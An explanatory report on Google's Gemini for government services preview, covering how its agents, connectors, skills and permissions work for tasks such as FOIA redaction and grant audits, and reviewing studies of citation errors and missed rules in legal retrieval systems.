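# Gemini for government services: Google's October 2026 preview for public agencies

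## What Google announced and the terms needed to follow it

Gemini for government services is a set of AI agents for office work in US federal, state and local agencies. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and other software to carry out a task in several steps. Google announced the product in Washington on 20 October 2026, at the summit of Google Public Sector, its arm for government customers. Google Cloud published the press release, *Google Public Sector Launches Gemini for Government Services* (2026), that morning.

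The package combines instructions for common government tasks, links to software that agencies already use, Google's general Gemini platform and agents from other companies (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*, in the trade site FedScoop). The tasks Google listed include policy interpretation, regulatory adherence, procurement and compliance support, constituent engagement, plain-language translation and document intake.

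Those headings are broad enough to cover most of what a government office does. EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* (2026) gives more concrete examples. An agent could compare an applicant's tax form, lease and pay statements and point out mismatched details or a missing signature. It could check suppliers' proposals against a tender's criteria and flag grant expenses that lack supporting paperwork. For a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that gives the public a right to federal records, it could find relevant material and suggest passages for an employee to consider blacking out.

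Google also said that the service respects the permissions set in an agency's existing systems and points staff to the records or rules behind an answer. Employees are to make the consequential decisions. This last condition matters a great deal because the harm from a mistake varies so much by task, from a minute of a clerk's time lost to a false alarm about a missing signature to the permanent exposure of a medical detail that was missed before a file was released.

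### Three products with similar names

Gemini is primarily the name of Google's family of language models. Google has since used the name for many other things, two of which are easy to confuse with the October product.

Google announced Gemini for Government, without "services" in the name, on 21 August 2025. *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025) presented it as a complete AI platform for federal employees, with search across an agency's own data, image and video generation, the document tool NotebookLM, ready-made agents for research and generating ideas, and tools for employees to build their own agents. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which buys for the whole federal government, announced the offering the same day under OneGov, its programme of government-wide software deals. Google was still using the name in June 2026, when *Gemini for Government* (Moon,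 2026) described the platform to public-sector customers.

*Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) introduced the Gemini agent on 8 October 2026 as a single agent for all kinds of work. It answers questions, handles office tasks, makes images, writes and runs code, and works inside Gmail, Docs and Google's other office programs. Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, also announced versions with special tools and knowledge for financial services and legal teams. Gemini for government services followed twelve days later and builds on the same agent.

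In October 2026, Google added specialisation, mainly through skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that an agent follows to do one kind of task. Agents and links to agency data were not new to government, as Dahut had listed both fourteen months earlier.

The names also matter when reading the evidence. Will reported that, at the October summit, Dahut credited Gemini with a part in flight readiness for the Artemis II moon mission and mentioned its use across the Defense Department. Neither example involves the new product. In *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, Will (2026) reported in November that Google had extended its OneGov deal, but the expiring agreement was for Gemini for Government, not the new product.

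### A preview, with no date for general release

A preview is a release before general availability, and a private preview is open only to customers the company selects. Google uses both terms for this product, and the coverage is split between them. Will described it as "in preview for federal, state and local governments", which sounds as if any agency could use it. EconoTimes called it a private preview for select agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services and the State of Missouri.

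The narrower reading is probably right. Chris Hein, field chief technology officer at Google Public Sector, told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that Google was adding agencies to the preview to gather feedback, which suggests that Google controls who takes part. Hein expected broader availability later in 2026, but Nextgov/FCW reported that Google had set no target date. Google does not appear to have announced general availability by early December.

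### Agents, connectors and grounding in one office task

Google's examples include grant expenses. For instance, a state agency might pass federal grant money on to local charities, each of which sends in a quarterly expense report. A grants officer could ask the agent which expenses have no invoice and whether any purchase needed the agency's approval in advance.

An ordinary chatbot could use only what the officer pasted into it. An agent first splits the request into steps. It then fetches the expense report from the grants system, searches the document store for invoices, and compares them with the report line by line. The software passes each result back to the language model, which chooses the next step until it determines that it has enough information to write an answer.

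The agent is linked to the grants system and the document store by connectors, which let it read data in another system and sometimes change it. If a connector works under the officer's permissions, it should return only files that the officer could already open. A connector that can also change data is riskier, because a mistake can then alter the agency's records and not just a draft.

The question about approval calls for grounding, which means basing an answer on retrieved documents rather than only on what the model learned in training. The software searches a collection of rules and puts the passages it finds into the model's input. The model then answers from those passages and cites them.

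Grounding changes where errors occur more than it removes them. The model may misread the right passage, in which case a citation helps because the officer can open the rule and check. The search may also miss a document, such as an invoice that somebody scanned and saved under a meaningless file name. The agent then wrongly reports that the invoice is missing, and there is no citation to check. Such omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than misreadings, and they matter even more when the task is to find every record on a subject.

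### Where federal rules are published

For a federal grant, the relevant rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which collects the general and permanent rules of federal agencies by subject in 50 numbered titles. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, prints proposed rules, final rules and notices in the order agencies issue them. A final rule appears there first, then changes the text of the CFR on its effective date. The government revises the official edition of each title once a year and updates an online version continuously.

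An agent that answers policy questions therefore needs the right version as well as the right paragraph. In April 2024 the Office of Management and Budget published a rule in the Federal Register that raised the federal threshold at which an item bought with grant money counts as equipment from $5,000 to $10,000, effective that October. A $7,000 office copier bought under a new grant in November 2024 was below the new threshold but above the old one. An agent grounded in that year's annual edition would have given the officer the old threshold and accurately cited a superseded text.

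### How a FOIA request proceeds

Anyone, citizen or not, may file a FOIA request without giving a reason. The act covers executive branch agencies, but not Congress or the federal courts. There is no central archive, so the requester writes to the agency that seems likely to hold the records and describes them well enough for its staff to search for them.

The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, or up to ten more in unusual circumstances, such as when there are many records or they are kept in field offices. The deadline applies to the decision, not the delivery of documents. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that the agency must at least tell the requester within that time which records it will release and which exemptions it will claim. If the agency misses the deadline, the requester can go straight to court.

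The work itself begins with a search. FOIA staff work out which offices and systems might hold the records, and choose date ranges and search terms. Courts ask whether the search was reasonable, not whether it found everything. Reviewers then read what came back, set aside whatever falls outside the request, and look for material that the agency may withhold. The act has nine exemptions:

1. classified information on national defence or foreign policy
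2. an agency's purely internal personnel rules and practices
3. information that another statute protects
4. trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information
5. internal government communications that a legal privilege covers, such as drafts, advice before a decision, and lawyers' work
6. personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly invade someone's privacy without justification
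7. law enforcement records, if release would cause one of six listed harms
8. reports on the supervision of banks
9. geological information about wells

Some of this work is close to pattern matching, because a Social Security number is recognizable wherever it appears. But Exemption 5 can depend on whether a memo came before or after the decision it discusses, and Exemption 7 on whether a case is still open, and the page under review may not show either. Since 2016, the agency has also had to reasonably foresee, in most cases, that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Software that proposes redactions from the text alone should therefore be much better at identifying Social Security numbers than passages that depend on such context.

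An agency usually cannot withhold a whole document because one passage is exempt. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate, so reviewers redact (black out) the exempt parts and mark which exemption applies. If they redact too little, they expose people or investigations and cannot undo the release. Redacting too much breaks the law, but the requester can challenge it.

That remedy is an appeal to the head of the agency, which the requester has at least 90 days to file. The agency again has 20 working days to answer. A requester can also turn to the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), a neutral body that Congress set up to resolve such disputes. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombuds 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says the office responded to more than 6,000 requests for help that year. The last resort is a federal court, where the agency has to justify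 what it withheld.

FOIA does not cover state and local agencies, which Google also wants as customers. Each state has its own public records law, with its own deadlines and exemptions. Missouri's Sunshine Law gives an office three business days to act on a request. California gives an agency ten days to decide whether to release records. In Texas, an agency that wants to withhold records must generally ask the state's attorney general for a ruling first. A redaction skill written for FOIA's nine exemptions would need rewriting for each state.

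### The federal backlog

Federal agencies received about 1.2 million FOIA requests in fiscal year 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, according to Brechner's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*, a summary of official figures. For fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published* reports a record 1,707,197 requests, 13.7 percent more than the year before. Agencies also processed a record 1,635,055 requests, about 72,000 fewer than they received.

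The backlog is the set of requests still open after the legal deadline. It rose by a third in fiscal 2024, from 200,843 to 267,056, and simple requests took 44 days on average, up from 39, as Brechner noted. Agencies granted only 12 percent of requests in full. Not all of the others involved redaction, since many requests end because the agency has no such records.

For the following year, OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) compared the 15 Cabinet departments and 10 independent agencies, whose backlogs grew by another 27 percent. If backlogs in the rest of the government grew at the same rate, the total reached about 339,000. Adding the year's shortfall of 72,000 to the old backlog gives nearly the same number. Both are rough estimates, not an official count, but it is reassuring that they agree.

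Over the same year, those 25 agencies lost 16 percent of their full-time FOIA staff, and OGIS noted that many experienced people were among those who left the government. Combined with the government-wide rise in requests, that means roughly a third more requests for each remaining employee. An agency in that position has an obvious reason to want software that searches and proposes redactions, but it also has fewer people to check the results.

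## How the product works, according to Google

In the product announcement, Kurian divided Gemini for government services into five parts: skills, connectors, partner agents, a control plane and a network of partner firms. Digital Matters' *Gemini for Government Services* (2026) summarises that announcement, Dahut's account of the summit and Google's product page. These are marketing texts and give little technical detail.

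Google gives more detail in its manuals for Gemini Enterprise, the workplace AI platform it sells to companies and public bodies. The government product's page is in the Gemini Enterprise section of Google's website, so the manuals are probably a fair guide to how the product works. But they describe the general platform, and the government version may differ.

### The five parts

Skills contain the product's specialist knowledge. Google says experts in each field write them, and that the government set covers procurement checks, cross-referencing of regulations, and FOIA work with redaction. An agency can add its own skills if its subscription allows. According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*, an employee can type a skill's instructions in ordinary language and share it with colleagues if an administrator has enabled sharing.

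Connectors link the product to the agency's software for case management, finance, personnel and shared documents. Google names systems including Salesforce, ServiceNow, Oracle, Microsoft's document store SharePoint, and Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Drive. For other systems, a developer can build a custom connector with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI agents to data and tools. Many state offices still run benefit or licensing systems that a contractor wrote decades ago, so much of the installation work may go into custom connectors.

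Other companies build the partner agents. A product image in GadgetBond's *Google introduces Gemini for government services in preview* (2026) shows two agents for records work, "FOIA & Public Records Discovery" and "FOIA Document Redaction". Both are probably from SZNS Solutions, since Google has named no other maker of partner agents. If so, the product's most prominent use depends partly on another company's software, and an agency would have to ask SZNS as well as Google how well the redaction works and where the records go. Employees may not notice which agents come from partners. In *Enabling the agentic enterprise*, Thomas (2026) announced in April that Google was bringing partner-built agents into the Gemini Enterprise app, where they appear in the same gallery as other agents.

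The control plane gives an agency's security staff one place to set policy for all the agents, and it keeps an audit log.

The last part is a group of consultants and software firms that adapt the product to an agency and roll it out. Google named 13, including Accenture Federal Services, Deloitte and SAIC. *Google Public Sector unveils GBP-style Gemini partner push* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in November that Google had set aside $45 million for Gemini deployment and adoption work in US government and education. Google also introduced incentives for partners that take part in pre-sales work. An agency that asks one of these firms whether to buy the product should therefore also ask whether Google is paying the firm.

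### One FOIA request, from search to release

Suppose a reporter asks a federal agency for all its 2025 records about the decision to cancel a call-centre contract. The records are in SharePoint, Google Drive and the agency's email. Google has described the search, the suggested redactions and the employee's check. The other steps in this example are based on how FOIA offices work and on the Gemini Enterprise manuals.

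The officer gives the agent the text of the request. The agent suggests where to look and what to look for, starting with the contractor's name, the contract number and the dates. It then queries each system through its connector and reads some of the results. An agent could do better here than an ordinary keyword search. If the early results show that staff called the contract "Project Heron", the agent can search again for that name, which the reporter could not have known.

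The agent can find only what its permissions allow. A FOIA officer cannot normally open the contracting director's mailbox, and neither can an agent that works under the officer's account. Its results would include none of the director's emails, yet they might look complete. The agency could ask the director's office to run its own search. It could also give the officer much wider access, but misuse of that one account would then be far more dangerous. Limiting the agent to existing permissions is sensible for everyday office questions, but FOIA requires a search of the whole agency's records, which those permissions can prevent.

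If the search returns 1,200 items, the officer might discard duplicates and material about other contracts, leaving a review set of 400. The officer needs a fixed copy of this set because colleagues may edit or move the originals during the weeks of review.

The redaction agent then goes through the set looking for sensitive material, and proposes an exemption for each passage it marks. Some of its proposals might be these:

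| Passage | Proposed exemption | What the officer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's home phone number in an email | 6, personal privacy | Very little |
| The contractor's price per call | 4, commercial information | Whether the contractor keeps the price private, and whether it objects to release |
| A draft memo recommending cancellation | 5, internal advice | Whether the agency later adopted the memo as its official reasoning |
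| A remark that a manager missed a meeting because of surgery | 6, personal privacy | Whether the public has any interest in knowing it |

The remark about surgery may contain none of the words a pattern search looks for, and a language model should have a better chance of detecting it. The memo's status may depend on a press release that the agency issued two months later.

The officer accepts, changes or rejects each proposed redaction. The officer also has to read the unmarked passages, because someone who checks only the proposals will catch excessive redaction but miss passages the agent should have marked, which is the more dangerous error.

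Once the officer has approved the redactions, the agency needs an exemption log and a release copy. The log records each withheld passage, its exemption and ideally the person who approved it. The agency will want this log if the reporter appeals. In the release copy, the software must delete the withheld text, not just cover it with a black box, because readers can often copy the text underneath.

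According to Digital Matters's summary of Kurian's post, Kurian promises that a person will approve each consequential step a partner agent takes. In this example, the release is plainly consequential. So is the decision to leave 800 items out of the review set, though it looks more routine, and an agency should check whether the agent asks for approval at that step.

### The other office tasks

Policy research can involve several layers of rules. Suppose a caseworker asks whether a student counts as a member of their parents' household. The federal rule may give a general definition, the state manual a narrower one, and a memo from last month an exception. The agent has to find all three texts and work out which one prevails. If it cited only the federal rule, the citation would be real but would still mislead the caseworker.

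When checking bids, an agent can fairly easily tell whether a proposal includes a signed pricing form or exceeds the page limit. Deciding whether a supplier's past projects are "similar in size and scope" requires judgement, and a losing bidder may challenge the decision. In a grant audit, matching an expense to an invoice is mostly a comparison of dates, names and amounts, but deciding whether a conference trip served the grant's purpose also requires judgement.

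When an agent checks an application at intake, the mismatches it finds often have innocent explanations, such as a change of job or address. A mismatch is a reason to ask the applicant about it. If an office rejects the application instead, the applicant could lose a benefit because of a small comparison error.

Google also lists plain-language translation, in which the agent rewrites an official notice so that an ordinary reader can follow it. The employee who checks the new version should look first for omissions, because a letter that explains a decision clearly but leaves out the 30-day appeal deadline is worse than the original.

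### Whether the data stays in place

Google says the product reads data where it already sits, so agencies do not have to move records into Google. Gemini Enterprise offers this, but it also offers the option of moving records into Google. An agency can choose between the two wherever a connector supports both, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*.

The first method is data federation, or live search. When an employee asks a question, the software queries the source system directly, without copying the source into Google's index. The second is data ingestion, which copies the data into that index in advance and searches the copy. *Gemini Enterprise*, a guide on Google's developer forum, explains that ingestion also creates vector embeddings. These are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a search for "ended the agreement" can find a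 memo about "contract termination".

Live search is always current, but Google Cloud warns that its results may be of lower quality because it has no index. This is a drawback for records requests, since the method that leaves the data in place is also more likely to miss a document. Google gives no figure for the difference, but an agency in the preview could measure it by running a few completed FOIA requests through both methods and counting how many of the known records each one finds.

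The available methods also vary by system. Microsoft's SharePoint, OneDrive and Outlook support both, according to Wombatech's *Connect a third-party data source*, a copy of an older Google manual page. The page lists ServiceNow among the generally available connectors with ingestion only. Google says the new product connects to ServiceNow, so either Google has since added live search for it or some of that data does not stay in place. Live search for Confluence, a shared notebook for teams, was still in public preview.

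The older Gemini for Government had even stricter limits. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed in November 2025, named Google's own Cloud Storage and BigQuery as the two authorised stores for agencies that had to meet the FedRAMP High security standard. An agency with its files in SharePoint would have had to copy them to Google first. Google may have widened the list since, and the new product may have different limits, so a federal buyer should get the current limits in writing before relying on live search.

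Even live search moves some data. A language model can work only on text in its input, so when the officer asks for a summary of the draft memo, the memo's text has to be sent from SharePoint to the model, while the original stays in SharePoint. The forum guide describes this access as transient, with nothing stored or indexed. But the summary is a new document that may quote the memo at length. "Data stays in place" is best understood as a claim about where the main copy of the records is kept, since their contents can still leave.

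Google Cloud's *Set up a Microsoft SharePoint data store* explains that a live search also sends the employee's query to Microsoft, which may link it to that employee's identity. If the agency has connected several live sources, the query may go to all of them. An investigator who searches for a whistleblower's name could thus disclose it to every company whose system is connected, and each company's own terms and privacy policy then apply.

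### How permissions carry over

In live search, each employee signs in to the source system and the agent searches under that account. SharePoint applies the account's permissions, just as it would if the employee searched there directly. When an administrator removes somebody's access, the next search should reflect it.

Ingestion is more complicated because Google's copy needs its own record of who may read what. The record links each document to a group, such as the team on a particular investigation, and each group to its members. An employee can find a document only if they belong to a group linked to it. Google refreshes both sets of links by synchronising with the source on a schedule.

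The agency can choose to synchronise group membership as often as every 30 minutes or as rarely as every seven days. Suppose it chose seven days, the last run was on Sunday night, and an investigator leaves the team on Monday morning. SharePoint stops them opening the case files at once, but Google's copy of the membership list includes them for almost another week. Until the next run, Gemini could still find and quote Google's copies of the files for them.

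The more frequent incremental updates, which run every three hours by default, pick up new and changed documents but not membership changes or deletions. A file deleted on Monday therefore remains searchable until the next full synchronisation. SharePoint also has an optional real-time update, but Google Cloud notes that it covers documents and not identity data. An agency that copies sensitive files should probably choose the 30-minute setting for identities, though even this leaves a short gap.

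Neither method corrects permissions that were already wrong. Many offices have an old folder of personnel files that nobody remembers but every employee can open. Its obscurity has offered some protection, but an agent that searches everything an employee can open will find it.

For live search of SharePoint, administrators can include or exclude particular sites and folders, and these limits apply to changes as well as reading. They also choose which actions the connector may perform. A FOIA office could let the agent search widely but not alter anything, which would suit the task and remove one source of risk.

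### Training, encryption and network controls

Google said it would not use agency data to train its foundation models without permission, EconoTimes reported. Foundation models are the general models that underlie all of Google's AI products. The promise addresses the fear that a model trained on a confidential record might later reproduce it for a stranger.

Google's promise not to train its models on an agency's data without permission leaves several points that the contract would have to settle. The promise doesn't cover how long Google keeps questions and answers, or which of its employees can read them when something goes wrong. It applies only to Google's models, so a partner agent needs a separate promise. It also doesn't specify who can give permission, which might be an agency's lawyer who signs an amendment or a clerk who clicks "agree" on a feedback form.

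If an agency copies data into Google's index, it chooses the region where the data is stored. Google requires encryption for the US and EU regions and holds the keys by default. The agency can instead manage its own keys and make the stored copy unreadable by disabling the key. This encryption protects stored data but does not hide it from the model, which needs readable text to work.

Some connectors can also send all their traffic from a fixed set of internet addresses. The agency can then set its own system to accept connections only from those addresses, so someone who steals the connector's password cannot use it from elsewhere. For SharePoint, administrators can select Microsoft's separate government clouds, including the one for the Defense Department. The general manuals describe all these settings, and each depends on the connector. The agency has to choose them correctly, and the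 defaults are not always the strictest.

### What Google means by deterministic

Google often uses the word "deterministic" when it promotes skills and agents. A process is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, as with a spreadsheet formula. Language models are usually not deterministic because they pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so two runs on the same memo may mark different passages.

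Google Cloud has promoted Gemini Enterprise as a combination of generative AI and "deterministic business logic". SiliconANGLE (2026) explained the phrase as strict business rules that ensure agents do not make things up or break company policy, but this claim is too strong, at least for skills.

A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, reference documents and short programs. According to Google Cloud's *Agent skills*, an agent at first loads only the skill's name and a short description. If a task seems to match the description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them. It opens the reference documents or runs the programs only when a step calls for them.

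Only the programs are deterministic. A program that looks for Social Security numbers will find the same ones in the same file every time. The language model does everything else, including determining whether the skill fits the task and how to carry out an instruction such as "mark medical information". It may also give the program the wrong file or fail to run it.

A deterministic program can still be wrong. If a poor scan has turned a zero into the letter O, the program will miss that Social Security number on every run. Consistency is still an improvement in one respect, because a tester who finds a consistent error can fix it once, while an error that appears in one run out of twenty may never show up in testing.

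Google's more careful statements are consistent with this. In the same explainer, Google Cloud says that skills have "higher determinism" than ordinary instructions and that moving arithmetic into programs can help reduce wrong guesses. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a guarantee.

Part of the system could also be deterministic in a second, stronger sense. TechRadar's *The connective tissue between your data your people and your goals* describes a tool in Gemini Enterprise that lets employees draw a workflow as a diagram, with "if this, then that" branches and points where a person has to approve. If ordinary software enforces an approval point, the work stops there whatever the model produces. A skill can also contain the instruction "ask the officer before you release the file", but then the work stops only if the model follows it. The model will nearly always do so, but even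 a rare failure is a problem when the action is irreversible. Google promises human approval in partner agents but doesn't explain which of these mechanisms provides it. For the release of records, an agency should insist that software enforce the approval.

The manual for skills also states that they "are not available for use with agents", which seems to contradict the idea of the product. "Agents" here most likely means the separate agents in the Gemini Enterprise gallery, while skills work with the main assistant. If the same limit applies to the government version, an agency could write a skill containing its state's exemptions, but a partner's redaction agent would be unable to use it.

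Skills can also change, since their owners can edit them and an administrator can suspend or remove them. A FOIA office might therefore process two similar requests, in March and June, under different instructions. Google says that its platform logs each use of a skill and that developers can keep old versions. The office would want to record the version number in its exemption log so that it can later explain why it treated the two requests differently.

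### What Google has left out

Google does not appear to have published any error rates for the product. To judge records search, an agency needs to know what share of the relevant records the agent finds (recall). For redaction, it needs to know what share of exempt passages the agent marks (recall) and what share of its marks are right (precision). For policy questions, it needs to know how often the cited text supports the answer. The Department of Health and Human Services and Missouri had been testing the service for several weeks before the announcement, so some results of this kind may exist, but neither Google nor the two agencies seem to have released them.

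Google also does not seem to have said which Gemini model the product runs on, or how much notice agencies will get when the model changes. A new model may follow a skill's instructions differently. An agency that spends a month checking redactions in the preview would have to repeat at least some of those checks after a model change, and without notice it would not know to do so.

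## Tests of cited answers and compliance checks

Google says Gemini for government services points staff to the records or rules behind its answers. Even a citation to an exact page and paragraph can fail as proof in four ways.

| What goes wrong | Example | What the reader sees on opening the citation |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A made-up section of the federal grant rules | Nothing, so the error is obvious |
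| The source does not support the claim | A real section on computers, cited for a claim about vehicles | A mismatch, if the reader looks closely |
| The source is out of date | The old $5,000 threshold for equipment | A passage that agrees with the answer |
| A controlling rule is missing | A federal definition without the state's exception | A passage that agrees with the answer |

Old and missing rules are the most dangerous, because an officer can check the citation, find that it matches and still be wrong.

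Invented sources get the most publicity. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving such material, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. About 25 percent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. The rate then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1.

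A grounded system should rarely invent a source, because its software can link each citation to a retrieved document. The other failures are therefore a greater concern for Google's product.

### How to score a cited answer

Researchers often use two measures. Citation precision is the number of citations that support their claims, divided by all citations. Citation recall is the number of fully supported claims, divided by all claims. (This is not the same as recall in document search.)

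Suppose a grants officer asks about travel costs and gets an answer with eight claims and ten citations. A grader opens every source and finds that seven of the ten citations support their claims, so precision is 70 percent. The sources fully support six of the eight claims, so recall is 75 percent.

Neither score drops if the answer omits a relevant requirement, such as the agency's advance approval for the trip. A rule that has since been replaced can also fully support a claim. An answer could therefore score 100 percent on both measures and still lead the officer to approve a cost that the agency should reject.

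### Legal research tools since 2024

The best-known test of commercial tools is a Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, first posted in 2024. It covered products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which ground their answers in large legal databases. The study counted fabricated citations, answers that misstated the law, and answers whose cited source was real but did not support them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes the result too narrowly, as fabricated citations in 17 to 33 percent of responses.

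Two years later, another Stanford team tested newer tools from the same companies on a task much closer to government work. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law contained a particular provision. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is a technical name for grounding.) The answer key came from tables that Labor Department attorneys spend about six months a year compiling. Westlaw's survey tool got 58 percent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent, compared with the 50 percent that answering "yes" every time would have scored.

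Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent. Westlaw's tool often cited real laws on a related subject in its false positives. For example, when asked whether a state could deduct overpaid food assistance from unemployment benefits, it repeatedly cited laws about deducting child support. Lexis+ AI was also inconsistent. When the team asked it 24 questions about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of the answers changed.

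Stanford's own research tool, STARA, scored 83 percent. The team then reviewed STARA's 181 apparent false positives and found that 135 were correct, because the government's tables had missed the provisions. That raised its score to 92 percent. The commercial tools did not get the same full review, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but a check of 47 disputed Westlaw answers found only five correct. An agency that tests Gemini against its own experts' answers will probably find that some of the experts' answers are wrong too.

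STARA's real mistakes included using outdated rules and missing others. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, it quoted a formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. That formula is still in the state's code, so even an up-to-date copy would not have prevented the error. STARA also searched only statutes, so it missed rules on part-time job searches that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had put in regulations or policy documents.

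*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals, reports much more favourable results. In July 2025, Vals put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had produced it. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent overall, compared with 69 percent for practising lawyers who worked without generative AI. On accuracy alone, the products averaged about 80 percent.

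These results should be discounted somewhat because companies could withdraw their products before publication and at least one participant was a Vals customer. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers, so they may have lost points for omitting items in the model answers. Still, it would be hard to argue from these results that unaided lawyers are a safe standard while AI is unsafe.

The Vals and Stanford results probably differ mostly because the questions were different. Vals usually asked about one jurisdiction and told the products where to search. Average scores fell by 14 points on the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions. A caseworker's question about what one section of a known manual says is similar to most of the Vals questions. Asking which of three overlapping rules prevails is harder, so the caseworker should trust that answer less.

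### Small error rates in long answers

An error rate can look low or high depending on whether the researcher counts claims or answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. The test used 317 expert-validated questions about the GDPR (the European Union's privacy law) and Luxembourg's civil code.

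The best system used keyword search and GPT-5. On the GDPR, only 1.5 percent of its claims lacked support or contradicted the evidence, but 20.1 percent of its answers contained at least one such error because the answers had about 18 claims each. If every claim had an independent 1.5 percent chance of being an error, about 24 percent of answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain one. The actual figure is a little lower because some answers contained several errors. On the civil code, where answers averaged 7.5 claims, 8.3 percent contained an error. The worst systems, which used a small open model, made errors in nearly half of their answers.

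Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. For the best system on the civil code, this rate is 16.6 percent of answers, twice the broader rate. Under their definitions, the stricter rate should not exceed the broader one. The broader rate matches their count of individual answers, so it is safer to use.

They also found high error rates on questions with a false premise. For example, a grants officer might ask which form waives the audit for a small charity when no such waiver exists. The model should point out that there is no waiver, but it may instead cite a real form for something else.

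Gemini models have had similar trouble. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's older and cheaper models, on 532 questions about Canadian case law. A second Gemini model judged that the retrieved documents supported about 77 percent of Flash's claims. Restricting the search to the cases that legal experts had used raised the figure only to 78 percent, so better search would have done little to stop the model from adding unsupported claims.

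In a sample of 25 unsupported claims, about 60 percent were reasonable conclusions that the automated judge had failed to match to the text, and 40 percent were hallucinations. Since 23 percent of all claims were unsupported, this suggests that roughly 9 percent of all claims were hallucinations, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

### When the answer needs several rules

The experiment closest to Google's grant example comes from South Korea. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) used a language model to help write 231 questions about spending under government research grants, based on 56 official questions and answers. The rules form a hierarchy from statutes down to a practitioner's manual. A statute may permit a cost, a decree may add a condition and a notice may set the spending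 limit.

With ordinary search, only 52.6 percent of the citations from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the answer key, a list of expected rules. Ju and Lee raised the figure to 65.7 percent by combining a better search method with a format that made the model list each claim under the rule it came from. Both figures probably understate citation precision as defined above, because a citation that supported its claim would still count as wrong if the rule was not on the list.

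The search results are more worrying. Standard search put every rule needed for an answer among its top ten results for just 39 percent of questions, and the improved method did so for 45.9 percent. The improved method succeeded on about 90 percent of questions that needed a single rule, but on 10.5 percent of the hardest group, which combined conditions with features such as references between documents. When search missed a rule, the model had to answer from an incomplete set, and every citation in its answer could still be genuine.

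This difficulty is common in regulation. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the conditions governing an obligation are routinely stated elsewhere. But the difficulty varies with how the rules are organised. When Ju and Lee ran the same search methods on questions about US health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure, each method found at least 90 percent of the relevant rules.

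Retrieving more documents only partly solves the problem. When Ju and Lee gave an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, exactly the rules it needed, all its citations matched the answer key. When they added related but irrelevant rules, 82.3 percent matched.

### From a missing signature to an allowable cost

For a compliance check, a model must also read the applicant's or grantee's file. Some checks only require it to confirm that something is present, while others require it to judge whether a cost or a person meets a standard. A model that does well on the first kind may do badly on the second.

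Even a missing signature can be hard to detect, because a signature is a mark and not readable text. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4.1 read 93 percent of the text fields correctly on 1,000 insurance forms but only 48 percent of the checkboxes. A far smaller model trained on the forms got 99 percent of the checkboxes right. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025 and current models are probably better, but an agency should test marks on a page separately from text. *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (2025) describes a system for bank cheques in which a general image model often needed help, because its top-ranked guess was not always the signature. An employee can check this kind of result with one look at the form.

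The procurement benchmark in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) includes a water project with a planned duration of 180 hours instead of 180 calendar days, an error a model can catch from the passage alone. It also includes tenders that omit the qualifications bidders need. Catching those omissions requires knowledge of what a complete tender should contain.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a task similar to a grant audit. A language model checked 11 loan applications against 36 policy rules, making 396 checks in total. It marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant and 25 as lacking information, and sent two for manual review. These figures do not measure the model's accuracy.

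In individual cases, the model found exceptions that nobody had marked, such as missing collateral. But it failed to flag missing covenants, which are a borrower's promises to the lender, and marked one rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception. It also correctly reported a rule as unmet when the input lacked some of the required documents. In a grants office, a result like that could lead staff to demand an invoice that a charity had already submitted to another system.

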